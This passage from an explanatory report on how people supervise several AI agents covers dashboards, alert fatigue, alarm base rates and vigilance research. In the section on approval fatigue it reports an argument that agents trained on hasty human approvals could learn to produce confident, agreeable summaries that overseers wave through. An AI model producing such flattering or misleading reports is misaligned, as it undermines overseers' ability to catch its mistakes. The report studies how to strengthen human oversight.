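That is debatable, because a supervisor can do other things before noticing that an agent has stopped. With five agents and one-minute waits, the supervisor would be busy for 15 minutes in every 16, so five would still be possible. However, the agents would spend 75 per cent of their time working instead of 80. Cummings and Mitchell say they meant their formula as a more cautious upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

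In their experiment, twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defences. After turning to a drone with a problem, operators took 81.5 seconds on average to give it a solution. Drones waited in a queue for an average of 35 seconds. When operators failed to realise that a drone needed them, the wait averaged 263.7 seconds, though it varied widely.

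Adding the waits to the formula reduced the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The 36 per cent reduction came with the most automated version, in which drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. So people lost track of the drones even when they had little routine work.

Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators who used it fixated on improving the schedule and neglected the drones. A panel that ranks agents by need could distract a supervisor in the same way. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are less certain than the overall finding that unnoticed waits were long.

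The formula gives an estimate of how much a panel would help with the agents that work for 12 minutes and then need 3 minutes of attention. If the supervisor took 263.7 seconds to notice each stop, the fan-out would be 2.6. Glancing at a panel every five minutes, with an average wait of two and a half minutes, would raise it to 3.2. An alert that brought the supervisor over immediately would raise it to five, as long as no other agent needed help at the same time.

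In all these figures, the supervisor has no time for other work. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. That limit alone would reduce five agents to three and a half. A supervisor spending only a quarter of the day on agents could manage just one agent. If each agent needed 3 minutes of help at a time, the supervisor could run eight in that quarter only if each could work for 93 minutes without attention.

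A higher fan-out also doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also expect each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grows, since the person has more to remember when switching between them.

### ParallelPilot

Programmers already face this problem with coding agents. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several agents at once, most often three. Participants arranged terminal windows side by side and watched for a spinner to stop. They often missed updates when they looked away even briefly, and some returned to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer. They most reliably missed questions and errors, the events that most needed an immediate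 response.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with three parts: a planner, a logger and what they call an ambient dashboard. The dashboard has a row for each agent and three columns, headed "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". Every task is a card, which moves between the columns as the work proceeds. The cards of active tasks use three colours:

| Card | Meaning | What the developer can read on it |
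|---|---|---|
| Blue | The agent is running | The files it has touched and a one-line summary |
| Yellow, glowing and blinking | The agent has a question, has hit an error or has been inactive for a long time | A one-line explanation, such as the agent's question |
| Green | The agent reports that it has finished | A request to check the result |

A green card moves to "Done" only after the developer accepts the work, so the panel keeps the agent's claim of success separate from the developer's judgement. Buttons on the card open a longer record of what the agent has done and the agent's terminal, where the developer answers questions.

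The dashboard refreshes about every 2.5 seconds from the logger's records, which the logger collects from the agents' conversations every 2 seconds. A new message may therefore take up to 4.5 seconds to appear, plus the time the language models need to summarise it and decide whether the agent needs help. This delay is negligible for a supervisor who glances at the panel every few minutes.

In terms of the four rules, ParallelPilot shows every agent in a fixed row and blinks a card when its agent needs the developer. It doesn't rank the blinking cards, so a question that takes ten seconds to answer looks much like a crash until the developer reads the text. It also doesn't show expected progress, so the slow invoice agent would appear as a steady blue card. With three or four agents, a developer can make up for these gaps by reading every card, but that would take longer with eight and would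 be impractical with eighty.

### The ParallelPilot study

Sixteen developers from one company, most with limited experience of running agents in parallel, worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with GitHub's Copilot alone. Each developer had a laptop and two extra monitors. Each project consisted of six tickets, or small programming jobs, with a limit of 20 minutes. Long and colleagues varied which tool developers used first and which project they used it on.

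| | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished, stalled or needed input (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
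| Feeling in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute with the tool, ran about one more agent at their busiest moment, and found that tracking took much less effort. These differences were statistically significant, as were those in noticing and overall progress, but the small rise in perceived control was not.

It is impossible to tell how much of this came from the dashboard. ParallelPilot's planner worked out which tickets depended on each other and which would change the same file, then divided them among agents. Before using the tool, developers watched a five-minute video that introduced it and the researchers' framework for supervising parallel work. The planner or the video could have increased output without any status display. The number of agents is especially hard to attribute to the dashboard, because the planner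 proposed three by default and developers with ParallelPilot ran 3.25 at their peak.

Long and colleagues found that participants who reported the largest improvements in planning and coordination also tended to gain the most in tickets per minute. Those who reported the largest improvements in monitoring felt more efficient, but their output did not rise measurably more than other people's. With 16 participants, these correlations are weak evidence, but they suggest that the planner helped more with speed while the dashboard helped more with comfort. Developers rated the dashboard the most useful part, at 6.88 out of 7, slightly above the planner at 6.63.

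The study's conditions probably distorted the size of the effect in both directions. Developers who finished all six tickets had nothing more to do, which may have hidden some of the tool's advantage. Of the eight who started with ParallelPilot, six said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it, which would also narrow the gap. But nobody had to review or merge the code, and Long and colleagues checked that the reported changes existed without measuring how good they were. Some of the extra speed might therefore disappear in ordinary work, where somebody has to find the mistakes.

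The ratings also suggest that the overview changed what developers paid attention to. Their sense of overall progress improved by 2.63 points, but their knowledge of what each agent was working on improved by only 1.06, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. One developer described focusing less on individual agents and more on the whole. Others missed the tedious checking, because going back and forth between sessions had helped them remember what each agent was doing.

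## Alert fatigue and when a panel should demand attention

Suppose each of the eight agents completes one substantial step a minute, such as entering an invoice or sending an email. That makes 3,840 steps in an eight-hour shift. Suppose also that four of those steps need a person, and that the panel's detector catches 95 per cent of such steps but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. On average, it catches 3.8 of the four problems and raises 77 false alerts. The supervisor gets about 80 alerts, or one every six minutes, and only about 5 per cent of them are real.

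### Base rates and predictive value

Most of the detector's alerts are false alarms, even though it judges 98 per cent of steps correctly, because the base rate of problems is low. Only one step in 960 needs a person, so the 2 per cent of good steps it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95 per cent of bad steps it catches.

Statisticians call the share of alerts that are real the positive predictive value (PPV). If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of problems that the detector catches, and *f* the share of good steps that it wrongly flags, then

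PPV = *s*·*b* / (*s*·*b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

| Detector | Alerts per shift | Problems caught, out of 4 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 80.5 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 80.7 | 4.0 | 5% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 11.5 | 3.8 | 33% |
| Catches 75%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 4.9 | 3.0 | 61% |

Catching every problem barely changes the PPV, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2 per cent raises it to a third. The detector in the last row misses one problem in four, but most of its alerts are real.

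A designer could get close to the third row by having a slower, more expensive model check each flagged step. If that model dismissed 90 per cent of the false alerts and only 5 per cent of the real ones, the supervisor would get about 11 alerts a shift, a third of them real. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same kinds of screen, the second check would remove fewer false alerts.

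The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged steps that are fine. It is extremely high for the first detector, since only one unflagged step in about 18,800 has a problem. The supervisor can therefore trust the absence of an alert far more than an alert.

### The cry-wolf effect

People respond to fewer alerts, and more slowly, when most of them are false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) tested how people busy with another task responded to alarms when 25, 50 or 75 per cent of them were real. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were real. The rest tended to respond to all of them or none.

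A supervisor who did the same with the first detector would answer 5 per cent of its alerts and deal with one real problem every five or six shifts. With the third detector, they would deal with 1.3 problems a shift, and with the last one 1.8. The supervisor would therefore deal with the most problems using the last detector, even though it misses the most. If they answered every alert, the last detector would be the worst of the four, so designers need to know how people respond. A supervisor who could check an alert in two seconds would probably answer more of them than these participants did.

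False alerts don't always have this effect. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that two aircraft might pass too close to each other, 45 per cent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or took longer to respond. They had often started to resolve the conflict before the alert came. These controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could recognise a false alert without much effort. A supervisor working on something else has to stop to check each alert, and a much higher share of those alerts are false.

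### Compliance and reliance

The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting system. Compliance is acting when there is an alert, and reliance is not acting, or not checking, when there is none. In theory, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. A rational supervisor with the first detector would be sceptical of each alert but work without checking between alerts.

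Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked while they flew simulated drones, searched the ground and watched for system faults. One group had no automatic fault monitor and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had monitors that were 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's model, which predicts that false alerts make people slow to check a reported fault, while misses make them watch the gauges themselves and neglect the mission.

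Later work found that the two responses are not fully independent. In the experiments Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) report in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, misses lowered only reliance, but false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, found a similar asymmetry. Compliance did not depend on the NPV, but reliance depended on both the PPV and the NPV. After a run of false alerts, a supervisor may therefore ignore the panel and also go back to reading logs, even though the panel is almost always right when it is silent.

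Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than none. That figure should not be used as a target for agents, because faults are far more common in such experiments than during a supervisor's shift. When faults are rare, a detector can be 98 per cent accurate and still produce alerts that are almost all false.

### Alarms in intensive care

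Hospitals have the best field data on alarms. In a case the American press reported in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted over 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. The 381,560 audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six kinds against the recorded signals.

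| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (heart quivering instead of beating) | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower form) | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 96.7% |
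| All six | 12,671 | 88.8% |

One patient produced 45 per cent of the alarms, so the overall average is a poor guide to a typical patient. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak signal in the six limb leads, although the signal in the chest lead was strong enough for software to detect. One badly matched detector can therefore produce nearly half of a unit's alarms. Similarly, a single agent working on an unusual website could produce a large share of the alerts on a supervisor's panel.

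A true alarm may still require no action. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 made up about one in 320 of all alarms for this rhythm, true and false, but all 12 were life-threatening.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms without measuring how nurses responded, so their data show the conditions for alarm fatigue but not its effects. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an earlier count that comes closer to measuring usefulness. Staff in one unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days, and 5.5 per cent of them led to a change in treatment, almost the same share as for the supervisor's first detector. Staff had set off another 26 per cent themselves while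 handling the patient or equipment. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that responding to alarms takes up 35 per cent of an intensive care nurse's working time.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, several hours after lightning had disturbed the plant. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

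*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists the excessive number of alarms as one of several causes. The control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. The graphics gave operators no overview of the process, and the operators tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

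Unlike the alarms in intensive care, many of the 275 alarms at Milford Haven were probably correct, because the plant really was in trouble. But even if every alarm had been correct, nobody could read, understand and act on one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call too many alarms in too short a time an alarm flood. If a service that all eight agents use went down, the supervisor could face a small flood of eight accurate alerts at once, all with the same cause.

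### Security operations centres

Security analysts see the lowest proportion of real alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications about the offices where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. In one large operation, about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, if a filter passed 99 per cent of the real alerts and 1 per cent of the others, about 99 per cent of the alerts left for analysts would still be false.

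Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67 per cent of them. Vectra sells products meant to solve this problem, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. If 0.01 per cent of those alerts came from real attacks, a team would receive one about every other day.

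Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming for high severity, and relying on the severity scores their tools assign. Ndichu and colleagues point out that each habit creates a blind spot that a skilled attacker can exploit. They define alert fatigue using three measurable quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. The last two would also be useful on a supervisor's panel, since both can worsen while the detector stays the same.

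Comparing figures between fields requires care because "false positive rate" has two meanings. Ndichu and colleagues use it for the share of harmless cases wrongly judged harmful, while Drew and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false. The supervisor's first detector would have a rate of 2 per cent by the first definition and 95 per cent by the second.

### When an alert is worth the interruption

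An alert is worth raising if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the loss caused by the interruption. Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the supervisor's time, including the time to get back into their own work, and an unnoticed fault wastes an hour. The alert is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 2/60, or 3.3 per cent.

By this standard, even the first detector is useful if the supervisor answers every alert. Its 80 alerts take up 161 minutes a shift and save 228. But 161 minutes is a third of the shift, close to the share of time that intensive care nurses spend on alarms. The experiments on the cry-wolf effect suggest that the supervisor would soon stop answering. The third detector saves the same 228 minutes with only 23 minutes of interruptions.

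How likely a fault must be before a panel interrupts someone should depend on how much harm the fault would do. If it would waste only ten minutes, the panel should interrupt when the fault is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. If a wrong payment would take 40 hours to sort out, one chance in 1,200 is enough. A panel that uses the same threshold for every kind of fault will therefore raise too many alerts about trivial problems, too few about serious ones, or both.

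The panel should reserve its top two notification levels for faults that are both serious and urgent. A steady amber tile is enough for any fault that can wait until someone's next routine glance.

### Alarm-rate targets

The process industries try to control alert fatigue by limiting the number of alarms. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), first published in 1999, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable. It rates one every five minutes as manageable, one every two minutes as likely to be over-demanding, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009, treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the maximum manageable.

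Such targets are easy to measure, and managers can use them to tell when a control room is overloaded. However, they are based mainly on industry experience rather than controlled experiments. They are also meant for operators whose main job is to watch the plant, so a supervisor with other work would need a stricter limit.

A panel can also meet the targets and still be nearly useless. The first detector's 80 alerts in eight hours amount to 240 a day, which is within the manageable range, but 95 per cent of them are false. Short bursts of alarms can be lost in an average. The 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have been within ISA-18.2's daily limit if spread over 24 hours. The standard therefore defines a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes and sets a separate target for the share of time spent in one.

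A team with a numerical target may meet it by deleting alarms or raising thresholds without checking which faults they will miss. A team that tracked the PPV and the number of missed faults alongside the alarm rate would notice the damage.

### Removing alerts that call for no action

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. If nobody can say what the operator should do about a signal, it belongs in a log or on a status display. A notice that an agent has finished its task would fail this test unless somebody is waiting for the result.

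At the hospital, this rule could have silenced the alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which made up a third of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Guidelines recommend no treatment for this rhythm, and none of its 4,361 alarms coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The manufacturer's default for this alarm was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning.

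Settings for individual patients matter too. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the limit of 130 beats a minute. Together, the patient's heart rate and rhythm alarms made up about 8 per cent of all audible alarms in the five units. Drew and colleagues suggest raising the limit for such a patient to 150 and announcing the irregular rhythm only when it starts or stops. With the higher limit, however, a worrying rise to 145 would go unannounced.

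Alarms can also wait until a condition has lasted long enough to matter. In one cardiac unit, 91 per cent of the 6,196 alarms for a change in the ST segment, a part of the heart's electrical signal, ended within a minute. Doctors diagnose a temporary shortage of blood to the heart only if the change lasts at least that long. A one-minute delay would have cut the alarms to 542. But using a delay for ventricular tachycardia would have held back all 12 life-threatening alarms by half a minute. A panel can safely delay an alarm about slow web pages if the agent often recovers from them, but not an alarm about an agent that has begun deleting records.

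Some alerts persist after somebody has dealt with the problem. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, separates plainly false alarms from "nuisances", which are correct under the system's settings but continue because the software has not detected the controller's solution. A supervisor's panel would create a nuisance if a tile kept blinking after the supervisor had supplied a missing password. The panel also should not raise an alert when the supervisor pauses an agent, or it will repeat the hospital's problem of staff setting off alarms.

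Security centres use machine learning to remove harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe a system at one organisation that found 99.6 per cent of the most critical alerts while wrongly flagging 0.001 per cent of the others, and another that cut false alerts by 53 per cent. These are among the few results from real operations. Most research uses public test data, so it is uncertain how well such filters work elsewhere or as conditions change. An attacker who understands a filter can also design an attack to look harmless.

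The usual safeguard is to set a limit on missed threats, typically below 2 per cent, and suppress as many alerts as that limit allows. With four problems a shift, a supervisor would need weeks of records to tell whether a filter was staying within the limit. Somebody would have to review a sample of the suppressed steps, since the supervisor never sees the alerts the filter wrongly removes.

### Likelihood displays

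A panel can show how likely a problem is, instead of only switching an alert on or off. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested this with people who were doing a tracking task while also watching four numbers and deciding whether they indicated a signal. A simulated monitoring system showed them the likelihood of a signal in colour or synthetic speech. The displays could help people divide their attention between the tasks, and did not necessarily require more of it.

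For the supervisor, the first detector's alerts could be split into two grades. Suppose that a stricter threshold catches 75 per cent of problems and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of good steps:

| Grade | Alerts per shift | Real | PPV | What the panel does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 10.7 | 3.0 | 28% | Interrupts |
| Possible | 69.8 | 0.8 | 1% | Marks the tile and waits |

The supervisor gets 11 interruptions instead of 80 but can still check the other 70 alerts. The lower grade is the weakness because it contains one of the five real problems among 69 false alerts, and the supervisor will soon learn that lower-grade marks almost never matter.

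A graded display also needs accurate probabilities. If an alert is labelled "likely", the supervisor has to know roughly how often such alerts turn out to be real, and somebody has to check that figure against past shifts. Sidekick's yellow, orange and red show only the number of errors in a row, though they look like a likelihood scale.

### Holding messages until a natural break

An alert disrupts people less between tasks than in the middle of one. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2008) describes a system that held notifications until it detected a break between tasks. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The system detected breaks reasonably well but did not reliably tell major breaks from minor ones.

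A supervisor who is absorbed in a task may not take a break for an hour. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) therefore studied "bounded deferral", in which the system waits for a suitable moment but delivers the message anyway after a maximum delay. The choice of maximum involves a trade-off. If the supervisor's breaks come at random, on average *m* minutes apart, and the maximum delay is *c* minutes, the share of messages that reach a break in time is 1 − e^(−*c*/*m*), and the average delay is *m* times that share. With breaks every ten minutes on average:

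| Maximum delay | Messages delivered at a break | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 26% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 3.9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 7.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

A three-minute limit hardly helps, because three-quarters of the messages still interrupt. A fifteen-minute limit works much better and suits a question about which template to use, though the agent that asked may sit idle while it waits. Even a five-minute limit could be too long for a payment that will go out in five minutes. The limit should therefore depend on each message's deadline, if the panel has that information.

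Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the alert threshold to the person's workload. Their system is designed for a submarine sailor who monitors nearly a thousand networked devices and also operates the combat system. It estimates workload from data the submarine already collects, without body sensors. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, count as high workload. When workload is high, the system shows only the most serious alerts.

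An intrusion may do the most damage just when a sailor is busy. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of an attack separately, and lower the threshold when outside communications are active. Their system must also keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly give the operator a sample to review. The design is untested, and they call its central assumption, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, a hypothesis. An office version might use the supervisor's calendar and call status, but it would also need a separate estimate of how much harm each agent could do.

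### Grouping requests from several agents

Eight agents can each behave reasonably and still interrupt the supervisor constantly. If the panel collected the first detector's alerts and delivered them every half hour, the supervisor would get 16 groups of five instead of 80 interruptions. But each alert would wait 15 minutes on average, and only 10 per cent of faults that needed attention within three minutes would be reported in time. *Calm Agent* identifies the same trade-off and adds that giving priority to one task makes the others easy to overlook, but it leaves open how to coordinate them. Its prototype keeps an agent's question visible until the user reads or dismisses it, without moving the typing cursor into the reply box.

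Grouping alerts by cause avoids most of the delay. If a login service fails and stops five agents, the panel can show one alert, such as "LOGIN SERVICE, 5 AGENTS STOPPED". Grouping would also have helped at Milford Haven, where the operators needed to understand a few underlying faults. Security software similarly combines hundreds of related alerts into one incident. Ndichu and colleagues describe DeepCASE, which groups sequences of events with similar contexts so that analysts can judge each group once. DeepCASE reduced the analysts' workload by about 90 per cent and underestimated the risk of fewer than one event in 100,000.

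That result comes from one evaluation, and a new installation has no labelled groups to work from. Grouping can also hide a separate fault. If a sixth agent stopped at the same moment because it had locked a customer's account, a poorly designed rule would group it with the login failure, and the supervisor would think that restoring the service had fixed all six agents. The panel should keep all six tiles visible and show which recover.

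Grouping also works for approvals. With batch review, an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together, instead of asking about each one. The supervisor can see how related actions fit together and answers far fewer requests. Batch review suits only reversible actions, because the agent has already carried them out by the time the supervisor looks.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

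*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. People who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose skill and become less able to spot mistakes. If developers then train agents on those hasty approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve without much thought.

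The evidence for this chain is uneven. Decades of automation research support the claim that people lose skill and awareness. Mitchell and colleagues also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. But much of the evidence specific to current AI is self-reported, and the brain measurements they cite come from people writing essays with a language model rather than supervising agents. They present the training loop as a possibility and give no example of it happening.

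One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The air traffic controllers kept responding to real alerts despite many false ones, which suggests that fatigue is not inevitable, at least for trained specialists who are watching the situation anyway.

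Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and they recommend some of these tools, including batch review. However, a tired supervisor may not read an explanation, and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI, because no display can make up for a shift that is too long.

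The remaining objection is that agents that reliably do what people intend will need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such agents and that training on human preferences can reward agreeable output over correct output. This rebuts the case for abandoning supervision now, but it does not show that every improvement in agents makes supervision worse, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes also does less harm when a supervisor misses one.

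Their proposal for measuring the decline is useful even if the wider argument is exaggerated. An organisation can track whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share of requests, or it can plant known errors and count how many reviewers catch. Planted errors give more direct evidence, because shorter reviews may only mean the work has become familiar. But they add alerts to a panel that may already have too many, and the records could be used to judge employees rather than to improve the panel.

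## Showing how far the automation can be trusted

Once a team removes needless alerts, its panel may look normal for hours at a time. People who only watch a quiet display get worse at detecting rare signals, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and people with other work to do may almost stop checking. One proposed remedy is to continuously display the system's confidence in its work, so that the supervisor knows when to look more closely.

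### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, radar observers on British patrol aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching their screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

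Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps, and to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with many other tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

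Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a memo telling supervisors to watch the panel carefully would probably not help.

People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are infrequent, so they are more likely to miss rare faults. A status tile that stays lit is easier to detect than a brief radar blip, although the benefit of a longer signal levels off at about four seconds.

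The evidence on watching several displays at once is contradictory. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, but people missed signals throughout. A supervisor watching eight tiles might therefore miss signals from the start of a shift, even if their performance doesn't get worse.

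### What declines

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a signal from its background, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false reports),

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose somebody detects 84 per cent of signals at first and reports a signal on 16 per cent of the occasions when there is none, so that *d′* is 2.0. An hour later, they detect only 69 per cent. If their false reports have fallen to 7 per cent, *d′* is still 2.0 and they have merely become more cautious. If their false reports are still at 16 per cent, *d′* has dropped to 1.5 and they have become less sensitive.

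Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens. Early experiments gave conflicting results, and a later analysis of many studies found losses of sensitivity in a wide variety of tasks. Critics replied that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false reports. The false-report rate can then barely fall, so growing caution looks like lost sensitivity. When the critics added decoys that resembled the targets, the apparent loss disappeared. Some recent analyses instead find lapses, periods when the person is not attending at all. Klein and Feltmate doubt that there will ever be a single explanation.

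A larger or brighter tile helps a supervisor who has become less sensitive to signals, but it helps less if the supervisor is thinking about something else. People tend to overestimate at first how often signals will occur, then report fewer as they learn the true rate, so growing caution about reporting them may be a reasonable response to experience. A supervisor of a reliable agent could learn to dismiss doubtful signs of trouble in the same way.

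### The complacency experiments

In most vigilance experiments, people watch continuously for brief signals, but a supervisor of agents glances at a panel between other jobs. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment closer to this situation. Its 24 participants kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between an aircraft's tanks, while software monitored four gauges for them.

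In every ten-minute period, 16 faults made a pointer drift off centre. If the software detected a fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If it missed a fault, a green light marked "OK" stayed on, although the gauges below it showed the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the software caught the same share of faults throughout, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all participants that the software was imperfect and told them to catch any faults it missed.

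People whose software varied in reliability soon caught over 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose software stayed equally reliable throughout caught far fewer in every period after the first. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a fuller version with 40 participants, in which the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. Later reviews quote average detection rates of 82 per cent with varying reliability and 33 per cent with constant reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with both kinds of software.

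The 1992 report explains the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and stop questioning that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. Users of current AI tools sometimes check on them in a way that fits this account. One person told Chang and colleagues that they checked an AI system's to-do list and then switched to other work. This habit would catch a bad plan but not a later mistake.

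The level of reliability made no measurable difference to the people with consistent software. Those who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as those who had to catch two, even though seven misses should have been ample warning. But the experiment had only 24 people divided among four arrangements, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The group used to consistent software then improved, but did not catch up with the other group.

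### Whether people checked too little

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some short-lived faults. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person should look and then measure how often they did.

The earlier formula for random glances gives a rough estimate of how often participants looked. If they missed nothing when they looked, detecting 33 per cent of ten-second faults corresponds to a glance every 25 seconds on average, and detecting 82 per cent to one every 6 seconds. Looking every 25 seconds is not obviously negligent, especially since the researchers had told participants to focus on the other two tasks.

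But the people with inconsistent software had the same instructions, caught far more faults, and did no worse at steering or managing fuel. This is strong evidence that the others checked less than they should have, since they could have checked more without doing measurably worse at their other tasks.

The size of the effect in an office is harder to estimate. At the experiment's rates, a participant would have 96 to 336 faults to catch in an eight-hour shift, while the supervisor in the example has four. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but did not test this.

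An agent's reliability already varies from one kind of work to another. A display of the agent's confidence would reveal this variation, which a plain green tile hides, and could help keep the supervisor alert without anyone deliberately making the agent erratic.

### Confidence displays in cars

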